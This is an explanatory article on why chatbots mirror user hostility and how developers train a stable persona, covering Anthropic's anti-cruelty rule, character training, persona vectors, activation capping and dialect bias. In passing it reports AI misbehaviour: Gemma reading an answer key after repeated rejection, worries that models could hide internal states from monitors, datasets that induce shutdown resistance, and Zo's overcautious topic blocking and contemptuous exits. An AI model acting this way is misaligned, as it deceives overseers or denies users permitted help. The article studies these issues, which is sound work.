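Anthropic has since turned the same concern into a rule for users. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the rule on 8 October 2026, effective 12 November. The *Usage Policy* forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The rule comes at the end of a list that otherwise concerns harm to people and animals, such as bullying and the promotion of self-harm.

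According to Goa, Anthropic intends the rule for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". The rule exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark themes in creative writing, and testing or research. All four complaints about the job application letter would therefore be allowed, including the one that calls the chatbot a useless piece of shit. The rule doesn't mention profanity, although NEWStalk 870 told its audience that Anthropic was warning users not to swear.

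News reports also differ on the penalty. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, describes ending the chat as the main means of enforcement and points out that the rule doesn't explicitly mention bans. But the policy's general terms allow a ban, since they let Anthropic warn, limit, suspend or cut off anyone it suspects of breaking its rules. The policy also covers people who use Claude through another company's product, so somebody could break the rule by tormenting a shop's customer service bot. Claude's ability to end chats didn't apply to such products when Anthropic introduced it.

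Critics object first that there is nobody to protect, as in The A.V. Club's headline *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends*. Goa reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, and Pope Leo XIV have both rejected the idea that AI could be conscious. But the researcher Kyle Fish put the chance that Claude is conscious at 15% in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave itself 15 to 20%. The model's estimate adds little evidence, since developers' training shapes how a chatbot talks about itself.

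Anthropic argues that even a small chance of preventing suffering can justify a precaution that barely burdens users. The dispute is therefore over how much each measure burdens them. Ending one chat is a small burden for a user who can open another, but suspending an account is a larger one. Goa also complains that the company still won't state what the rule protects.

The rule may also mislead people about what chatbots are. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* (CubicleZombie, 2026) mentions critics who say the policy anthropomorphises software. They have a point about how such rules are reported to the public. NEWStalk 870 opened its article on Searchable's figures and the new policy by telling readers that their chatbot has feelings, which is far more than Anthropic claims.

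Searchable's chief executive, Chris Donnelly, supports the rule partly because demeaning behaviour towards chatbots could spread to how people treat each other, 葉 reports. That is plausible, but Searchable's data cover only messages to chatbots, so they can't show whether swearing at ChatGPT makes people ruder to colleagues.

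## Training a chatbot to keep its character under hostility

Anthropic uses its rule against cruelty to try to change how users behave. Developers can also train a chatbot to stay civil with users who are cruel anyway. Ordinary post-training already makes models copy some features of their users' style less closely. Developers use persona stability training to try to keep a chatbot's persona constant across users, topics and long conversations, so that a user who writes "you useless piece of shit" meets the same character as a polite user.

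To find out whether such training reduces hostile mirroring, researchers could send the same requests politely and rudely, before and after the training, and count the replies that attack the user:

Hostile mirroring = P(attack | hostile message) − P(attack | polite message)

The table gives invented results for one chatbot before training and after two different kinds of training.

| Chatbot | Attacks after polite messages (%) | Attacks after hostile messages (%) | Hostile mirroring (points) |
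|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Trained to be patient | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Trained to be scathing | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The scathing chatbot has a stable character and doesn't mirror its users, but it is far worse than the original. Researchers therefore need to look at the rates as well as the difference between them. No published study seems to have compared them this way for a chatbot trained to keep its character, though several have measured something similar.

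### Filters and goading

Some early work was on BlenderBot, a chatbot that Facebook trained largely on Reddit conversations. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, compared ways to make it less offensive. The simplest was a filter that left the chatbot unchanged. A classifier checked each user message and each reply, and if either looked unsafe, the system sent a stock answer that began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say" or proposed one of 1,087 harmless topics.

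Such a filter may miss a sneer, and if it misclassifies friendly swearing as abuse, the chatbot could change the subject needlessly.

To collect better examples for the classifier, Xu and colleagues paid crowd workers to goad chatbots into unsafe replies and label the results. The workers' tactics included hate speech, personal attacks and offensive remarks without profanity. About 39% of the 78,874 messages in the 5,784 conversations were offensive, and the chatbots wrote a third of those. If the chatbots wrote half of all the messages, roughly a quarter of their replies were offensive.

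This measures fairly directly how chatbots respond to hostile people. But an offensive reply could either agree with a slur or insult the user, and there was no matching set of polite conversations.

The researchers also considered removing offensive text from the training data. They warn that this can backfire, because their models often copied the user's words, and a model trained without abusive messages does not learn a better way to answer them. They therefore kept the abusive messages and replaced the answers with safe ones. The resulting model was safer than other chatbots of the time and remained engaging, without a filter.

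### Writing down a character

Stock answers are safe but give a chatbot little character. In character training, developers describe the traits they want and train the model to show them. Anthropic first did this with Claude 3 and explains the procedure in *Claude's Character* (2024).

Anthropic staff write a list of traits in the first person, such as "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear". Claude then generates messages that might bring out a trait, writes several replies to each while it can see the traits, and ranks the replies by how well they fit the traits. Anthropic uses the rankings to train a preference model, whose scores guide Claude's further training.

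A trait for handling hostility might be "I stay patient when people are rude to me". Claude could invent an abusive complaint about a job application letter, then rank the reply "It's back in the second paragraph" above "It's back, you lazy shit". The procedure needs no human ratings, although researchers check how each trait changes the model's behaviour. A weakness is that the same model writes the messages and replies and also ranks the replies. If it fails to recognise a sarcastic reply as hostile, the training may reward sarcasm.

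Anthropic gives no measurements in this account, either of hostility or of how stable the character is.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the traits Claude should have and explains the reasons for them. Anthropic says the document replaced an earlier list of standalone principles because models need to understand the reasons behind principles to handle new situations. According to the constitution, Claude's character and values should stay stable while its tone adapts, becoming more playful in casual conversations and more precise in technical ones. Anthropic compares this to the way people adjust their style to the listener without becoming somebody else.

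If users try to alter Claude's character through role-play, persistent pressure or psychological tactics, Claude "doesn't need to take the bait". Anthropic wants this steadiness to come from a secure sense of identity, since anxious people often behave worse than self-assured ones. The company also believes that stability is likely to go along with good character traits in general. This is a reasonable hope, but the scathing chatbot in the table shows that a chatbot can be stable without having good character traits.

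The constitution sets a target but doesn't measure whether Claude meets it. Claude Fable 5's replies in Guey and colleagues' abuse experiment fit the constitution, but nobody can tell how much the character training contributed without comparing them to replies from a version of the model that lacked it.

### How well a trained character holds

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published and tested a version of the method that anyone can use. They trained three small models to adopt 11 characters, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and a deliberately misaligned one that gives subtly harmful advice. Each character had a constitution of about ten statements.

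A larger model read the constitution and answered a set of prompts in character. The small model answered the same prompts without the constitution. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. For each pair, the training tries to minimise this number:

Loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(better) / P₀(better)) − log(P(worse) / P₀(worse))])

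P is the probability that the model now gives a reply, and P₀ is the same probability before training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. The loss falls when the better reply, here the one in character, gains probability relative to the worse one.

The researchers then trained the small model further on 10,000 reflections it had written about its own character and 2,000 conversations it had held with a copy of itself.

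One test added instructions such as "Ignore any notions of role-play" to 500 prompts. A classifier then tried to identify the character from the reply. Chatbots given a character only through a system prompt often reverted to an ordinary helpful assistant, while the trained characters held up best on average.

In another test, the original model wrote a first answer in its usual manner, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The table shows how well the classifier identified the trained character in that second answer. The F1 score accounts for both false identifications and missed ones, and a perfect score is 1.

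| Model | F1 after DPO only | F1 after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .79 | .95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | .66 | .86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .84 | .95 |

This test is relevant to hostility because a chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones. A model that can return to its character after giving a bland answer might also return to it after an insult. But "Tell me more" is a neutral message, and an exchange of insults probably has a stronger influence than one ordinary answer. Maiya and colleagues measured whether the intended traits appeared and did not test the models with hostile users. The method also worked for the sarcastic and misaligned characters, so it can make an unpleasant manner more stable.

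The researchers conclude that the training had little effect on general ability unless the character called for it. That is mostly right, but the effects on the loving version of Qwen were uneven. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.4%, with a standard error of only 1.2 points. Its score on a test of common-sense reasoning rose from 59.5% to 70.0%.

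### Persona vectors

Developers can also work on a trait inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces activations, lists of numbers that represent the model's intermediate results. A persona vector is a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced that year.

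The procedure starts with a description of the trait in ordinary language. Researchers collect replies that show the trait and replies that don't, average the activations for each group, and subtract:

v = mean(h | replies with the trait) − mean(h | replies without it)

Here h stands for the activations and v for the persona vector. To monitor the trait, a developer measures how far the current activations point along v. To steer the model, the developer adds a multiple of v while it writes:

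h ← h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it. For example, a developer could build a contempt vector by comparing scornful and civil replies to the same complaints. The developer could then see its reading rise when a user writes "A child would have known better", and subtract some of the vector before the chatbot answers. The vector could also be used to look for training examples likely to make the model more contemptuous.

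According to *The Assistant Axis*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues worked with traits such as sycophancy and the tendency to invent facts. Their vectors could detect character changes caused by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data). They also proposed steering the model during training to prevent such changes.

Too much steering damages the replies. When Maiya and colleagues steered Llama towards sarcasm, its answer to a question about vaccines turned into long strings of hyphenated words in capitals. A judge model rated the replies from character training more coherent than the steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the chatbot model. Maiya and colleagues also note that Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that scores on standard tests fell as steering grew stronger.

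These results concern traits, so a lower reading on the contempt vector would not prove that the chatbot insults fewer people. The model might express the same hostility through activity that the vector misses. Researchers would still have to read its replies to abusive users.

### Persona drift

Chatbots can gradually lose their assigned character during a conversation, a problem called persona drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Li and colleagues found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They suspected attention decay, meaning that the system prompt has less influence as the conversation grows. An instruction to stay courteous might therefore be weakest late in a long session, when the user may also be most frustrated.

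One way to measure drift is to ask the chatbot the same questions before and during a conversation. *SPASM* (2026) converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates:

Driftₜ = d(emb(rₜ), emb(r₀))

The answer before the conversation is r₀, the answer at time t is rₜ, and d is the cosine distance, which is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The questions, typically ones like "What motivates you at this stage of your life?", are designed to detect changes in motives and goals rather than in wording. A chatbot that gave the same account of its motives while swearing at its user might therefore show almost no drift.

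Drift can also occur without any hostility. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models by asking 25 questions at 12 points in a long coding session. Drift was common but varied widely between models, and it often appeared early instead of building up steadily. In one example that few users would mind, a model said it had no preference when asked after reading filler text, but answered "Python" to the same question during the coding session.

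### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* reports a way to use a model's activations to track its drift from its usual persona. The researchers had three open models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, answer 240 questions both normally and in 275 roles, which ranged from consultant to ghost. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the normal assistant. The resulting direction is the Assistant Axis, and a high reading along it means the model is close to its usual persona.

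Steering showed that the direction affects behaviour. When the researchers told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen. After they steered it away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

Llama's usual persona was most similar to traits such as patient and diplomatic, and least similar to traits such as petty, sarcastic and flippant. A hostile reply would therefore probably involve a move away from the Assistant end of the scale. But personas such as bards and ghosts also lie in that direction, so a low reading doesn't necessarily mean the model is being hostile.

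To see what causes drift, the researchers had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed close to their usual persona when they helped with coding or writing. They drifted much further in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Messages that caused drift included emotional confessions and demands that the model reflect on itself, such as "You're still hedging". That message is impatient, but the study had no category for abusive users.

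The model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. In one conversation, a user got Qwen to play a broker of inside information. A series of ordinary how-to questions then moved it back towards its usual persona, after which it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. If hostility works the same way, a user who stops swearing and asks a practical question may get patient replies again.

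Drift away from the Assistant also made harmful replies more likely, but the role mattered too. A model playing a demon gave more harmful answers than one playing an angel, although both were about equally far from the Assistant.

The researchers then limited drift with a method called activation capping, which corrects the activations whenever the reading along the axis falls too low:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

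Here v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current reading and τ is the lowest reading allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the reading is 3, the minimum of 3 − 5 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the reading to 5. If the reading is 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Unlike steering by a fixed amount, capping therefore has no effect while the model is in character.

The researchers tested capping on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona and then ask for something harmful. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the best setting from results on these same tests, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

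Harmful replies are only indirectly related to hostile mirroring, since a model can politely explain how to commit fraud or refuse the request with an insult. Capping might reduce insults because it pulls the model away from traits such as pettiness and sarcasm, but it might also suppress harmless changes of manner. It requires access to the model's internal activity during every reply, and it leaves the weights unchanged. The researchers conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to their persona, and they call for training that anchors them more firmly.

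### Frustration after repeated rejection

Preference training can greatly change how a model handles unpleasant users. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models tasks and repeatedly rejected their answers. Many of the tasks were number puzzles that had no solution, although the prompt described them as solvable. Some simulated users were neutral ("No, that's not right. Try again."), while others were disappointed, sarcastic or aggressive ("WRONG! This is pathetic. Do it again!").

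Another language model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. Gemma 3 27B's average score rose from 1.5 to 5.5 over eight replies to the number puzzles. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations showed high frustration (a score of at least 5), compared with less than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

Gemma mostly criticized itself, with lines such as "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem". Other models were harsher toward the user. After the user repeatedly rejected its answers about an obscure "De Monsa rule", Grok 4.1 suspected a trick and told the user to "Drop the pretense". The reply scored 6, the same as Gemma's self-reproach, because the scale measures the strength of the emotion, not its target. Grok's irritation was not mirroring either, since the user had stayed neutral.

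Two further tests help explain the spiral. When users wrote "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejecting the answers, frustration did not rise. When Soligo and colleagues kept the rejections but hid Gemma's earlier replies from it, about 14% of its fifth replies to the puzzles showed high frustration, compared with about 80% normally. Gemma's earlier outbursts therefore probably contributed to its later ones, much as a chatbot's own insults can lead to more insults. But hiding the replies also hid the failed solutions, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of emotional language.

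Post-training had made Gemma more likely to write frustrated replies. The researchers gave models the first 20 tokens of replies that had later become frustrated and had them write the rest. Of post-trained Gemma's continuations, 6% were highly frustrated, compared with 2% of its base model's and none of those from post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

### Training on calm replies

Soligo and colleagues first tried adding reassurance to Gemma's prompts, for example that it was naturally calm and didn't take criticism personally. This cut average frustration in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more. They kept the calmest of these replies, removed the reassurance from the prompts, and paired each reply with a frustrated one to the same puzzle. They then trained Gemma on 280 of these pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO).

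Across all the tests, the share of high-frustration replies fell from 35% to 0.3%. The training pairs contained only number puzzles, but the improvement carried over to factual questions, longer conversations and users with different tones. Gemma did no worse on tests of mathematics, reasoning and emotional understanding.

Training Gemma to imitate calm replies, without frustrated ones for comparison, did not work. One version became slightly more emotional. The models trained this way also wrote longer replies, averaging 836 and 1,074 words in one set of tests, compared with 447 before training. The extra length may have given them more room to express frustration.

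Gemma may not have become self-assured, despite the 0.3% figure. One of the preferred training replies includes the line "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase", yet the judge gave it 0 for frustration. A model could learn from such examples to avoid breakdowns but still grovel to an abusive user.

The same study comes closest to measuring hostility before and after training. In a separate test, a language model posing as a user tried to provoke each chatbot into anger, fear, depression or frustration, using tactics such as condescension and personal attacks. A judge scored the conversations for each emotion, counting hostile language and sarcasm among the signs of anger. Before training, Gemma had the highest scores for every emotion except anger. DPO lowered its scores to about the level of Llama 70B and Qwen 32B.

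The study still doesn't measure hostile mirroring, because the anger score also rises when a reply is short or refuses to cooperate, and the study had no polite user for comparison. Since anger was not Gemma's main problem, the results are also weaker evidence about whether DPO would help a model that regularly insults people.

DPO prevented spirals better than it stopped them. When the researchers had the trained model continue a highly frustrated reply from near its end, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more, a smaller share than for the original Gemma and about the same as for the base model. By analogy, a chatbot that rarely starts insulting people might have trouble stopping once an insult is in the conversation, which would be another reason to start a new chat after a quarrel.

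Another worry is that training might only hide the frustration. A model that stayed polite while something like anger still influenced its actions could be harder to monitor. Soligo and colleagues found evidence against this in Gemma, where training also reduced signs of negative emotion in the middle layers, but they warn that more capable models might learn to hide such states. Anthropic also wants to avoid training Claude to mask any internal states it may have, though it still wants Claude to use discretion in professional settings.

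*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that rejection alone makes Gemma 3 27B more frustrated, and found that it also makes the model more likely to break rules. Rejection raised the rate at which Gemma read an answer key by 38 percentage points. Fine-tuning the model on its own narrated solutions reduced both the frustration and the rule-breaking. Imitating calm replies had failed in the earlier study, so the kind of examples may matter as much as the training method.

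Jhaveri and colleagues also compared the original and fine-tuned models on identical conversation histories, so any difference in their replies came from the training. Otherwise, a calmer model's early replies would make its later replies calmer too. Researchers could test hostility in the same way, by giving both versions of a chatbot a transcript that already contains insults from both sides.

### Practice with difficult users

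Training data can also include conversations with difficult users. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite about 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the users were blunt and sceptical and the assistant's replies were warm and de-escalating. They chose de-escalation because it keeps a rapport with the user without mirroring hostility or accepting harmful ideas.

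They fine-tuned four small models on the rewritten conversations. All four became less likely to comply with jailbreaks or answer harmful requests, and their replies became warmer. Rewriting only the users' messages also made the models safer, but not warmer. A chatbot may therefore need training on good answers to difficult people. For the same reason, Xu and colleagues replaced the answers to abusive messages instead of deleting the messages.

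Of these methods, this one uses training data most like the conversations in which chatbots mirror hostility. But Cheung and Yang measured harmful answers and warmth, and did not count how often the chatbot insulted rude users. Their simulated users were also disagreeable rather than abusive, and someone who calls a chatbot a useless piece of shit is harder to answer kindly than someone who doubts its advice.

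Later fine-tuning can also change a chatbot's behaviour in unintended ways. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* presents 6,575 datasets that cause unexpected behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, though many read like ordinary training data. Machine learning researchers who looked at 64 of the datasets predicted a side effect correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer who has trained a chatbot to stay calm should therefore test it again with hostile users after any later fine-tuning, even if the new data has nothing to do with manners.

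## Keeping a steady character without a rigid manner

Training that keeps a chatbot calm with abusive users could also make it stiff with everybody else. A chatbot is rigid if it doesn't adapt its manner when doing so would be harmless or useful, and a developer who counts only the chatbot's insults won't notice this. Ideally, a chatbot could match a user's casual or crude language without becoming contemptuous when the user does.

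### Two slopes

Two numbers express this aim:

Hostility slope = change in the reply's hostility / change in the user's hostility

Informality slope = change in the reply's informality / change in the user's informality

To measure the hostility slope, a researcher makes the user's message more hostile while keeping the request and the level of informality the same. To measure the informality slope, the researcher makes the message more informal while keeping the request and the level of hostility the same. A slope of 1 means the reply changes as much as the user's message does, 0 means it doesn't change, and a negative slope, called divergence, means it changes in the opposite direction.

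The four complaints about the job application letter combine two levels of hostility with two levels of informality. The table gives invented scores from 0 to 10 for three invented chatbots. In each pair of scores, hostility comes first and informality second.

| Complaint | User | Full mirror | Rigid chatbot | Selectively adaptive chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
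| Crude but friendly | 0, 9 | 0, 8 | 0, 2 | 0, 8 |
| Hostile without swearing | 8, 1 | 6, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Hostile and crude | 8, 9 | 6, 8 | 0, 2 | 0, 8 |
| **Hostility slope** | | .75 | 0 | 0 |
| **Informality slope** | | .75 | 0 | .75 |

When the user's hostility rises from 0 to 8, the full-mirror chatbot's rises from 0 to 6, a slope of .75. It answers the last complaint with something like "you lazy shit". The rigid chatbot gives all four users the same courteous apology. The selectively adaptive chatbot tells the last user "Shit, my mistake, it's back in".

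The table is an illustration, and no established benchmark works this way. The right informality slope also depends on what the chatbot is for. A bank may want a slope close to zero, while a chatbot that people talk to for fun might benefit from a higher one. Like the earlier measure of hostile mirroring, the slopes don't show how hostile or informal a chatbot is overall.

A researcher who sent only the polite complaint and the hostile, crude one could not calculate either slope, because hostility and crudeness would change together. Chat logs pose the same problem if most of the hostile messages in them also contain swearing. A toxicity score may not separate the two either, since it can count "Shit, my mistake" as toxic. A developer who trained a chatbot to minimize that score would therefore tend to produce the rigid chatbot.

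### Zo's blocked topics

Zo, the chatbot Microsoft released after withdrawing Tay, had a safeguard that made it rigid. It wrote like a teenage girl and avoided the subjects that had got Tay into trouble. At its launch in 2016, it answered a question about whether Donald Trump was racist with "that kinda language is just not a good look", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*. It also would not discuss Brexit or Black Lives Matter.

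The block also affected people who weren't trolling. Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* describes the writer's on-and-off conversations with Zo over more than a year. When she wrote "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied "ugh, i hate that that's happening to you. what happened?" When she added that it was for being Muslim, Zo replied "so i really have no interest in chatting about religion". Zo also dismissed her mention of a song at her bar mitzvah, but not the message "We have church on Sunday". If she kept returning to a blocked subject, Zo left the conversation, once with the message "like im better than u bye".

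Zo used teenage slang even in its refusals, but it rigidly let one blocked word override the rest of a message. It therefore gave a friendly user a contemptuous reply, while someone who wanted to abuse Muslims could look for words that weren't on the list. Microsoft told Quartz that it used "checks and balances to protect her from exploitation". After Quartz's enquiries, Zo began trying to change the subject when a user mentioned Jews or Arabs, though it still eventually left the conversation.

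Another company, Automat, was already trying a more selective approach. Its chief executive, Andy Mauro, told Quartz that its "troll models" separated customers who made strongly worded but legitimate requests from people who swore at the bot for no reason. He said they worked "really well" but gave no figures. A present-day language model can also take the whole message into account, but putting a keyword filter in front of it would recreate Zo's problem.

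### Complaints about GPT-5

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* reports that people on several platforms called the new model "mechanical", "rigid" and "somewhat condescending". One wrote that GPT-4o had "mirrored warmth, play, presence". *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports complaints that GPT-5 could not follow the private language users developed with its predecessor. So some people missed a warmer manner in general, while others missed a chatbot that adapted to them.

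It is hard to tell how many of the protesters cared mainly about the model's manner. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. Some users objected to GPT-5's personality, including one who didn't care that it was smarter because "A lot of smart people are assholes". But many paying customers were angry that OpenAI had taken away their choice of model, and might have protested even if they had liked GPT-5's personality.

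The evidence from Reddit is similarly mixed. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) counted 4,898 posts on the site's main ChatGPT forum in the week after GPT-5's release, more than five times the usual daily rate. Of these, 27.2% contained at least one of three kinds of complaint: frustration with a version of the product, the loss of GPT-4o, or missing conversations. Missing conversations have nothing to do with tone, so the figure doesn't measure how many people found GPT-5 cold.

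*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested the complaint on the models and found no loss of empathy. GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini responded to the same scripted users in 14 emotional scenarios, with each scenario run five times per model. A language model then scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. Average empathy was 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis but more willing to give advice that should come from a professional.

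Keeman and Keeman conclude that users had mistaken this change in caution for a loss of empathy, but their evidence doesn't establish that. Every model's system prompt included the instruction "Be warm", which could hide differences in how warm the models are without it. GPT-5-mini is also a smaller model than the GPT-5 that people had complained about, and scores this close to the top of the scale leave little room for differences. A reply can also recognise somebody's feelings accurately and still sound impersonal.

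### Selectable personalities

OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days and then changed GPT-5. It said the model had "felt too formal" and the new version would add small touches such as "Good question", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. In internal tests, OpenAI found no rise in sycophancy, a concern after the flattering GPT-4o update that April. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted a personality warmer than GPT-5's "but not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o".

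In November, OpenAI released a model that was warmer by default (*GPT-5.1*, 2025) and expanded ChatGPT's selectable personalities to eight, including Professional, Friendly, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. A month later it added settings for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.

These settings mostly change a chatbot's baseline manner and don't determine how far it adapts to the user. Somebody who picks Friendly should get friendlier replies whether they write formally or crudely. In one of OpenAI's examples of GPT-5.1's improved tone, the user asks in a few plain words for an explanation of two baseball statistics, and the model begins "Nice, nerd stat time". This is more casual than GPT-5's opening, but the user hadn't written casually, so the example shows a more informal baseline and not how much the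 model adapts.

A fixed setting also can't suit every conversation. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo reports from the company's user research that most people don't want "different personas or split personalities". They want one assistant that adapts, for example by showing more empathy about health and being more direct about copywriting. Simo also warns against personalising a chatbot so much that it only tells people what they want to hear.

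Later updates dealt with adaptation more directly. In January 2026, OpenAI changed the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational and "better at adapting its tone contextually". Less than three weeks later, another update made its replies "more measured and grounded". OpenAI published no measurements of either change, so outsiders can't tell whether the model's informality slope rose, or its hostility slope with it.

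When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Free users didn't have that option, so the rest weren't necessarily content with the newer models' manner. OpenAI also promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses" in the same announcement, so it evidently thought that some rigidity remained.

### When a dialect looks like hostility

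A chatbot or filter that treats unfamiliar language as hostile can be unfair to whole groups of people. African American English has its own grammar and vocabulary, and its speakers can use it formally or casually, kindly or cruelly, but toxicity classifiers have often missed these differences. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. The bias came partly from the people who labelled the data. Annotators called fewer tweets offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in.

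Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same kind of bias that year in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* also summarises research from 2018 showing that a group's name can become a false sign of toxicity if it appears mostly in abusive training examples. A classifier with this fault could treat "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim" much as Zo did, even if nobody had put "Muslim" on a list.

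In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a model in the Detoxify package, still scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as Standard American English on average. Its scores for hatred of a group's identity were 8.8 times as high. Ghimire argues that the threshold people choose does more harm than the score itself. For example, suppose a harmless remark scores 0.06 in Standard American English and 1.8 times as much, about 0.11, in African American English. At the threshold of 0.1 that researchers used for the WildChat and ShareChat logs, only the second version would count as toxic.

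If a filter mistakes a user's dialect for abuse, the chatbot may turn cold or change the subject. The chatbot may also learn to avoid the dialect if developers use a biased classifier to score its replies during training. Human preferences can introduce the same bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites a 2025 study of bias against African American language in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during post-training.

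Chatbots can also give worse replies to people who write in varieties of English other than standard American or British. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) sent texts by native speakers of ten varieties of English to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and had native speakers judge the replies. Compared with replies to standard American and British English, replies to the other eight varieties were 25% worse for demeaning content, 19% worse for stereotyping, 15% worse for condescension and 9% worse for comprehension.

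That suggests checking, in addition to the two slopes, that replies don't become more hostile when the user changes only their dialect or register. A chatbot with a hostility slope of zero could still fail this check if it stayed civil with people who insulted it in standard English but talked down to friendly people from Lagos.

Imitating the user's dialect doesn't solve the problem. When Fleisig and colleagues asked the models to copy the style of the non-standard texts, the answers showed poorer comprehension and were especially prone to stereotypes. This fits the earlier experiment, in which speakers of African American English preferred standard replies. Chatbots may therefore adapt to dialect most usefully by understanding the user and staying friendly, without imitating the dialect. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 are old models, so the percentages may not hold today.

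Language models are biased against dialects in German as well as English. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, paired sentences in seven regional dialects with versions in standard German. All the models they tested associated dialect speakers with negative traits, and this bias also affected the models' decisions about people. Calling somebody a dialect speaker increased the bias more than showing the models text in the dialect did. These tasks tested what models infer about people, though, so a biased model might still answer a Bavarian user politely.

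### What studies of stability leave out

No published study seems to have measured both slopes, before or after persona stability training. Researchers who train or steer a chatbot's character do check that it hasn't lost other abilities, such as reasoning and emotional understanding. These checks are valuable, but a model can pass a test of emotional intelligence and still answer a joke in a stiff, bureaucratic tone.

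Keeman and Keeman measured both stability and something like responsiveness. All three models scored about 9.7 out of 10 for consistency, meaning a stable persona and coherent replies throughout a conversation, and close to 9 for empathy. The two qualities can evidently coexist, but the researchers didn't send the same message in formal and casual versions, and they compared different models rather than one model before and after training for stability.

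Role-play and style control are also imperfect substitutes for adapting to the user. A chatbot that can talk like a pirate on request might not relax when a user does. OpenAI says that GPT-5.1 follows custom instructions more reliably, and gives the example of a user who asks for answers of exactly six words. If that user then became chatty, the model would have to keep to six words instead of adapting.

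A proper test would extend the before-and-after comparison of hostile mirroring to all four kinds of complaint and have people score the replies separately for hostility and informality. If the training worked as intended, the hostility slope would fall and the informality slope would stay roughly the same. If both fell, the training would have made the chatbot more rigid.

### Separating crudeness from contempt in training

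Tantucci and Culpeper's "AI moral dilemma" suggests that a chatbot has to give up some of its human likeness to be restrained. But people also decline to return insults, and can do so without becoming formal. A bartender who says "Christ, mate, that's a shit day you've had" to a customer who is swearing at him is using the customer's kind of language without returning his hostility.

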